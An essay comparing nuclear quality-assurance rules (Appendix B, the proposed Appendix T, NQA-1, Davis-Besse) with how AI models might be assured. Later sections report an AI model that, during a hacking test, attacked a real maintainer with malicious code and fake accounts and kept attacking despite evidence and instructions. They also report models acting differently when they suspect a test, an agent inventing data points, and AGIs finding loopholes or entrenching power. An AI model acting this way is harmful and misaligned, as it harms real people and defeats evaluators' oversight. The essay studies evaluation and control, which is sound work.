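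Every license applicant had described a QA program that met the eighteen criteria, but Altman and colleagues found that in some cases the programs "were simply not implemented". At one project, someone had warned senior managers that the QA manager might try to expand his department to gain power, so they kept refusing his requests for more inspectors, whom he turned out to need. Elsewhere, managers seemingly ignored QA staff who told them about badly patched concrete. In other cases, three or four layers of management separated the on-site QA manager from the executive in charge, although Criterion I is supposed to prevent all these problems.

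The successful projects worked under the same rule. Florida Power & Light finished St. Lucie 2 in six years, with a nearly complete design and many of the people who had just built its twin. Arizona Public Service had never built a nuclear plant, but for Palo Verde it hired people who had and gave the main design and construction roles to one experienced contractor. When it began preparing the plant to operate, it made some of the mistakes it had avoided in construction, and the NRC proposed fines. Vogtle was the third success, about three decades before the trouble with the modules for its newer reactors.

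The NRC had failed too. Altman and colleagues wrote that its inspectors had concentrated on paperwork rather than on work in progress, and were slow to see that scattered findings were signs of a wider breakdown. At two projects, inspectors from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors helped reveal the extent of the problem by finding improper piping work. The NRC had also issued construction permits without properly examining whether applicants had the experience and ability to manage a nuclear project. Commonwealth Edison had warned in 1968 that written criteria might displace judgment of those qualities.

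So at these plants the companies did not follow the rule, and the regulator did not notice soon enough. Altman and colleagues say more detailed design rules would not have helped. They recommended that new applicants show they can manage the work, before getting a permit and about every two years during construction, and that independent auditors examine each project. They also wanted utilities to use QA to help managers rather than to replace them.

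Davis-Besse, in Ohio, shows the same weakness in an operating plant. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns and left some in place. Filters inside the containment building had been clogging with rust, and the company kept replacing them without tracing the rust to its source. This broke Criterion XVI, which required the company to find that source. The company's audits and corrective action program did not expose the cavity. A physical inspection of the nozzles led to its discovery, and the NRC had pressed for that inspection after other plants found cracks in their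 nozzles.

South Korea's QA rules for nuclear plants resemble the American ones, but they did not prevent fraud. In November 2012, the government disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts, including fuses and switches. The following May, after a tip, the regulator announced that a testing company had falsified reports on safety-related control cables. Two operating reactors had to shut down so that workers could replace the cables. The rules failed to expose the fraud because buyers accepted the certificates and reports as evidence. Repeating the tests on a few samples might have caught it years earlier.

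This is probably the best case for Devanney's view, but it also shows a limit. The cable had failed when tested under accident conditions, and the buyer saw only an altered report of the test. Product tests need honest records and independent checks as much as welder qualifications do.

### Why the record does not settle the cost or the benefit

All these cases are failures, and nobody has a comparable list of accidents that QA prevented. Altman and colleagues expressly did not try to measure how QA affected safety, or how much the problems at the troubled plants had reduced it.

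The history of construction costs does not isolate the effect of QA either. In Crawford's account of Devanney's book, the cost of building American reactors fell until about 1970 and then climbed steeply. Appendix B dates from 1970, but oil prices tripled soon afterwards, demand for new plants surged, and regulators tightened radiation limits and imposed new design rules on plants already under construction. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, government auditors counted 23 changes that required builders to add something or to tear out and rebuild existing work. The plant was planned to open in 1973 at a cost of $300 million, but opened in 1981 at a cost of $1.7 billion. Devanney blames radiation rules and changing requirements for much of the increase.

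The effect of QA rules is hard to isolate by comparing countries or industries, because they also differ in other ways. Devanney's shipyards have competitors, fixed-price contracts and a steady flow of orders. Korea was still building reactors in 2013 for about $2.50 per watt, a third to a half of American costs, which suggests that nuclear QA rules alone do not make plants expensive. But that was also the year of the cable scandal, so some of the savings may have come from skipping QA. Comparing safety-related and ordinary pumps in the same plant has a similar problem, because the safety-related pumps must also meet tougher design requirements.

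Appendix B does not seem to ensure quality when managers ignore it, and buyers may be tempted to stop checking once they see a certificate. There is much less support for the claim that Appendix B adds little to quality when a company takes it seriously.

### A lighter rule for repeat plants

The NRC has accepted part of the criticism. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the agency published a broad proposal on July 16, 2026, with comments due August 31. The proposal includes Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. The NRC can change the proposed text described here before adopting a final rule.

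The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports four complaints about Appendix B. Commenters say it leaves too little room to tailor a program to low-risk work or new technology. Its language dates from the 1970s and does not explicitly address digital systems, software QA or 3D printing. Many suppliers outside the nuclear industry do not know it. It also differs from international standards, which complicates buying from abroad.

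Appendix T has eleven criteria in three groups. Four cover management: the program and its organization, training, quality improvement, and documents and records. Five cover performance of the work: work processes, design, procurement, inspection and acceptance testing, and maintenance. The last two cover assessment, one by the company's own managers and the other by independent people with enough authority and technical knowledge. Software has separate requirements. The NRC based the appendix on ISO 19443, which adapts ISO 9001 for companies that supply the nuclear industry. An applicant could choose NQA-1 or another suitable standard, but would have to fill any gap between that standard and Appendix T.

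The applicant would also have to set out a graded approach. Appendix B already includes this requirement in general terms, and Appendix T would give more explicit direction. Appendix T would also cover some equipment that is not safety-related but still matters to the plant's overall risk. The definition of quality assurance would stay the same, and hold points, audits and nonconformance reports would remain as examples of acceptable controls. The proposal reorganizes process rules, and Devanney would presumably dislike much of it.

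Only repeat plants could use Appendix T. The applicant would have to name a first plant of the same design that had already been built and operated, and show that no departure from that plant changed the classification, design, manufacture, construction or operation of its licensed equipment. The application would also have to include procedures for carrying out Appendix T. The NRC reasons that the first project would have established which equipment the rule covers, completed its design and proved the methods for making it. NRC oversight of suppliers might then be unnecessary. That oversight is already modest, as NRC staff carried out 13 vendor inspections in fiscal year 2025.

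The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting, but most of the proposal's provisions are unrelated to QA. Appendix T may also do little to ease the supplier shortage. The Nuclear Energy Institute chose ISO 9001 for its own guidance partly because few suppliers use ISO 19443.

In its letter of July 24, 2026, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert committee that advises the NRC, found that Appendix T would adequately replace Appendix B at repeat plants. It also suggested that the agency consider allowing first plants to use Appendix T. NRC staff had told the committee that Appendix T supports every attribute of quality in Appendix B, and a single rule would spare suppliers from running separate programs for a first plant and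 its copies. The committee found the draft inconsistent about which equipment outside the safety-related category it covers. It also warned that the speed and breadth of the rulemaking could produce contradictions, and that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety weaknesses.

### New models and short release cycles

None of these nuclear documents concerns AI, but the NRC's reasoning suggests how a regulator might treat different releases. A newly trained frontier model resembles the first plant of a design more than a repeat, because its developer has changed the data, the scale or the training method and learns much of what the model can do only by testing it. By the NRC's logic, it should get the fuller set of checks. Installing an existing model in another data center looks more like building a repeat plant, except that the copy is closer because the weights are identical.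 Further training would be a departure from the reference design.

This distinction would be somewhat weaker if the NRC opened Appendix T to first plants. But the Advisory Committee argues for this on the grounds that the new rule is as thorough as the old one, and that argument does not imply that new designs need less checking.

A developer could reply that it cannot work on nuclear timescales. St. Lucie 2 took six years to build, which was fast for a nuclear plant, whereas major AI models come out several times a year. If it took months to decide whether a small deviation was acceptable, as Hartz described at Lake Charles, a model could be nearly obsolete by its release.

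The reply is some reason not to copy nuclear practice wholesale. But most of those six years went into building a power station. A QA program also belongs to a company, so a developer would not have to write a new one for each model. Hartz blamed the delays at Lake Charles on the distance between the people who had to agree. A developer that does most of its work in-house could have a qualified engineer rule on a minor deviation the same day. Criterion III already allows the independent checker of a design to work for the same organization.

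Serious problems are harder to resolve within a short cycle. Finding out why a model deceived its testers, for instance, could take longer than training the next one. Criterion XVI sets no deadline for finding the cause. An AI version would need a rule on whether the developer may release another model built the same way during the investigation.

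## The objection that a trained model has no specification to check against

An inspector can reject a pump that delivers 150 liters a second because its specification requires 200. The objection is that nobody can write a comparable specification for a trained AI model, so a QA program would have nothing to check the model against. This objection is weak for ordinary software, which nuclear QA has covered for decades, and even for software that an AI system helps to write, but it is much stronger when the model itself is the product.

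### Software with a written specification

Subpart 2.7 of NQA-1 covers software. The developer writes down what the program must do, designs it to meet those requirements, and has someone other than the designer verify the design. Testers check the finished program against the requirements, and every later change goes through review and approval. Programs that matter more to safety get stricter treatment. For software in a plant's safety systems, NRC regulatory guides also endorse standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers on requirements, testing, version control, and verification and validation. Verification checks that a program meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need.

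All of this depends on being able to trace a requirement to a test. Suppose a program must start an emergency pump when the pressure in the reactor falls below a set limit. A table links that requirement to the part of the design that reads three pressure sensors, then to the lines of code that start the pump when two of the three readings are low, and then to a test with pressures just above and below the limit. A reviewer can follow the links in both directions to find requirements that have no test and code that no requirement calls for.

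The links also justify testing only a few pressures. If a reviewer can see from the code that it treats every pressure below the limit the same way, two or three readings can be enough instead of thousands.

### Software written with AI

In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), Bhave, Simon and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory fitted AI-written code into this system. They work on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fusion fuel, moves through materials. Under their rules, the person directing the AI is the author of whatever it produces. A second person must review the work, and an AI can't replace that reviewer. Each change must include a log of the session and a note on how much the AI contributed, and must pass all of the program's tests.

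The team used AI coding agents to add two validation cases, in which TMAP8 has to reproduce a published experiment. One case covered tritium escaping from an irradiated lithium ceramic, for which the experimenters had also published a model. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 translated the model into TMAP8 but, following an ambiguity in the original paper, left out a term for tritium released as radiation damage heals. The code looked plausible but overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Automated checks alone did not catch the error, and finding it took a skeptical human reviewer and extensive testing. The root-mean-square difference from the measurements was 23.1 percent for a preliminary version of the model and 9.2 percent for a version with tuned parameters. Because the team tuned the model to the same measurements, the lower figure shows a good fit rather than a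 successful prediction.

The other case, on deuterium escaping from tungsten with a thin oxide layer, had no published model to copy. An agent running on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.4 helped the developer try different ways of representing the layer over about 70 recorded changes. When the developer asked it to read data points off a graph, it invented some without expressing doubt, so the team had to extract the data by hand. In long sessions, the agents also overlooked written instructions. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing essential rules with scripts that block a change until it complies, much like a hold point in a workshop.

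They report that an experienced contributor once took four or five days on a similar case, whereas a developer who barely knew the physics needed about six hours with an agent, though they caution that this was not a controlled comparison. They also conclude that NQA-1's software requirements are largely compatible with AI-assisted work. Two cases run by the framework's own designers are weak evidence for that, but the conclusion is plausible because a specification applies to code no matter who wrote it. The reviewer could compare an equation in the code with the physics and see that a term was missing.

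### The model as the product

Nobody can check a large language model for a missing term. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, attributes this to people using machine learning for tasks where they cannot define the right answer for every input, such as recognizing a person in a photograph. If they could, they could probably write ordinary software instead. The written requirement therefore stays general, and the training data in effect becomes the detailed specification.

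The training data may not match the requirement, and this can go unnoticed. In one of Adelard's examples, a model that should find abnormalities in medical scans learns to detect a hospital's name printed on the images, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. If the test images come from the same collection, the model will probably pass.

Reviewers of ordinary software also rely on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. Training adjusts a model's weights automatically, and no engineer can point to the weights that carry out a particular requirement. Retraining to correct one error can change how the model handles everything else, and the order of the training data can also affect its behavior. Testers cannot assume that a few inputs represent the rest, because a model may handle two similar inputs correctly and fail on one between them.

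Still, a trained model does have some specification, because AI developers write long documents on how their models should respond to requests about, for example, weapons or medical advice. Those are stated requirements, and a response that departs from them is a nonconformance in the sense of Criterion XV. The developer can find the nonconformance but cannot trace it to a faulty part of the design.

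### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI would become safe if its developers adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out specific behaviors and error tolerances for different uses of AI.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered him in February 2026. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) draws on his years as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. Such engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, and they have a detailed theory of how it works. They design tests to produce measurements they can compare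 with the theory, because a pass/fail result alone could hide something the theory leaves out. They also check their work and keep records meticulously. Appendix B mostly governs the checking and record-keeping, and presupposes that the engineers have such a theory.

Byrnes thinks this approach obviously cannot apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, in the way Achiam imagined. His example is an AGI that builds a company as Jeff Bezos built Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet, and an AGI would be valuable because it could invent such things. Byrnes also rejects the idea of specifying only what the AGI must not do. He argues that an AGI that obeyed the letter of a list of prohibitions would find loopholes, and that if developers could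 make it obey the spirit, they could write "Don't do bad things" instead of 300 pages.

In another sense, Byrnes hopes the answer is yes. Engineers could test the solar instrument for heat and radiation, but it had to work the first time it reached the sun's atmosphere. Developers can likewise test AGIs in confinement, but the first ones with a chance to entrench their own power irreversibly will have to behave well the first time. Byrnes considers the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for such a task. He guesses that the specification would have to describe an AGI's motivation or disposition instead of its actions. He doesn't know how to write or test one, and he doubts that AI companies have the culture, time or even desire to do such work.

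Byrnes is persuasive about design, but he undervalues a long list of prohibitions as a tool for checking a model's behavior. Two auditors could argue indefinitely about whether a model had done a "bad thing", but with 300 pages of specific prohibitions they could settle many of these disputes, even if the list did nothing to make the model obey. His example is also far more autonomous than a model that sorts insurance claims, and somebody could write much of the document Achiam wanted for that simpler model.

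### Training as a special process

A defender of Appendix B could reply that nuclear QA already handles products whose quality nobody can see by treating work such as welding as a special process. A developer could treat training the same way by approving data before use, writing down the training procedure, letting only qualified staff change it, and recording every run so that others could investigate a problem later.

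This comparison is an illustration rather than a published proposal, but consultants at Adelard support parts of it. They expect AI developers to follow a clearly defined process, and think version control for data, code and models need not differ much from ordinary software practice. Such controls could prevent mistakes like the contaminated refusal test in the earlier example.

The difficulty is in qualifying the procedure. Under ASME's welding rules, a company makes a sample joint, cuts it into strips, pulls some of them apart and bends others. The joint must roughly meet the minimum strength specified for the metal, and no opening in a bent strip may be larger than about 3 millimeters. The company must qualify the procedure again if it changes any of the variables listed in the rules, such as the type of metal, beyond set limits. Engineers can rely on a few test strips because they know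 what strength the joint needs and which variables affect it.

Training has no agreed equivalent. A developer can train a small model as a sample, using the same method, but a larger one may behave differently, and nobody has a reliable list of changes that are too minor to matter. Adelard adds that AI methods change so quickly that any standard of good practice might soon be out of date. Even a good standard might achieve less for AI than for ordinary software, where each stage of development gives engineers a chance to find faults from the stage before.

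Unlike welders, developers can test the exact product they intend to release as harshly as they like and still have it afterwards, because a copy of a model is identical to the original. But they need to know what to test for and how much testing is enough.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a developer runs n independent trials of a model without a failure, the result puts a statistical upper bound on the model's unknown failure rate p. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, and the 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when p is small.

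A thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails one of them, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

Running 30,000 trials is easy when the questions are short and software can mark the answers. If people have to judge the answers at five minutes each, the work takes 2,500 hours, and Adelard considers large-scale manual review impractical. The trials also have to be repeated if the model is retrained. Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 may be too high, because a service that answers ten million requests a day would then fail 1,000 times a day.

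The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and represent actual use. Thirty thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials. People who want to misuse a model keep trying requests until they find one that works, so their requests are not a random sample.

### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a pump on a test stand, software can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An investigator could find the code written for this purpose, but a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone writing such code.

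In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had described its human targets as simulated characters. In the institute's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue.

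Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even after 16 such edits. Yet after only about four, it was already more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A safety test that only asked Mythos 5 what it should do would have been falsely reassuring.

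Good results from some newer models are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in this experiment, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may be because it was more aware that its conduct might be under test. They left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, 30,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but not in use. Running more of the same trials would not help. More realistic simulations might, and the institute is working on them. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise testers to take bad behavior seriously even when a model has reasoned that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 reasoned that way about real people.

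### AI inside nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators face the same problem when a plant operator wants to use AI. The Canadian, UK and US regulators set out shared, non-binding principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). They write that nobody yet has a way to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the 3/n calculation does so when its assumptions hold. But those assumptions may well not hold in a plant, where equipment ages, conditions drift and accidents produce readings unlike anything in the test data. The regulators also think that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance of safety for most AI systems.

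The regulators would rather design the plant so that safety does not depend on the AI. Operators should choose the simplest technology that does the job, and can use a conventional system to keep the AI's outputs within a safe range. The most demanding uses are those where a failure would be serious and people have no time to check the output first. Elsewhere, an imperfect AI may be acceptable. For example, it could take over work in a sealed glove box if the benefit of reducing workers' radiation dose outweighs a negligible risk of damaging the box. The regulators regard existing nuclear standards as a starting point and expect operators to identify where AI does not fit them.

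Adelard's consultants took a similar view in 2026, judging it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. An operator would therefore have to justify the whole system, including the monitors and people that can step in when the AI fails, and show that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

This approach is harder to apply to a frontier model. An AI that adjusts a valve has a known range of safe settings, but nobody can list the safe outputs of a model that writes software or runs a business. Tight limits on outputs can also remove the benefit of using AI, as Adelard points out. A developer can still restrict which systems the model can reach. Järviniemi and colleagues call for the same in testing, where the test environment should prevent harm even if a model attempts it.

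### Assurance by argument

Even when a model has no complete specification to check it against, someone must decide whether to release it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, proposes basing decisions about critical systems on what the people responsible understand. British nuclear operators already write safety cases, which are supposed to demonstrate that understanding. Bloomfield worries that writing them is becoming an exercise in producing documents, and that AI tools will make it easy to generate coherent safety cases that nobody understands.

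The remedy would be two further documents. An Understanding Basis would set out the argument that people know enough to make a particular decision, along with the evidence, the simplifications in their models and the reasons the argument could be wrong. Each participant would also write a Personal Understanding Statement explaining what they understand and why it is sufficient, so that others could challenge them. Reviewers might also be given plausible but flawed arguments to see whether they notice the flaws, or be required to defend their conclusions without AI tools.

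Suppose a model makes no attacks in 30,000 simulated runs. That could count as a pass on a checklist. Under Bloomfield's scheme, the manager approving the release would have to explain how often the model suspected a simulation and why the result should hold when customers use it. If the manager had no good answer, that would be a reason to delay the release.

Bloomfield calls the work preliminary and has not yet tried it on real decisions. The work would not supply the deep theory that Byrnes says high-reliability engineering needs, although it could show that nobody has one. A manager under pressure could write a confident statement and ignore the doubts, much as some utilities in the 1980s described QA programs they never carried out. The argument would still need accurate records of the data, training and tests, which ordinary QA is well suited to provide.
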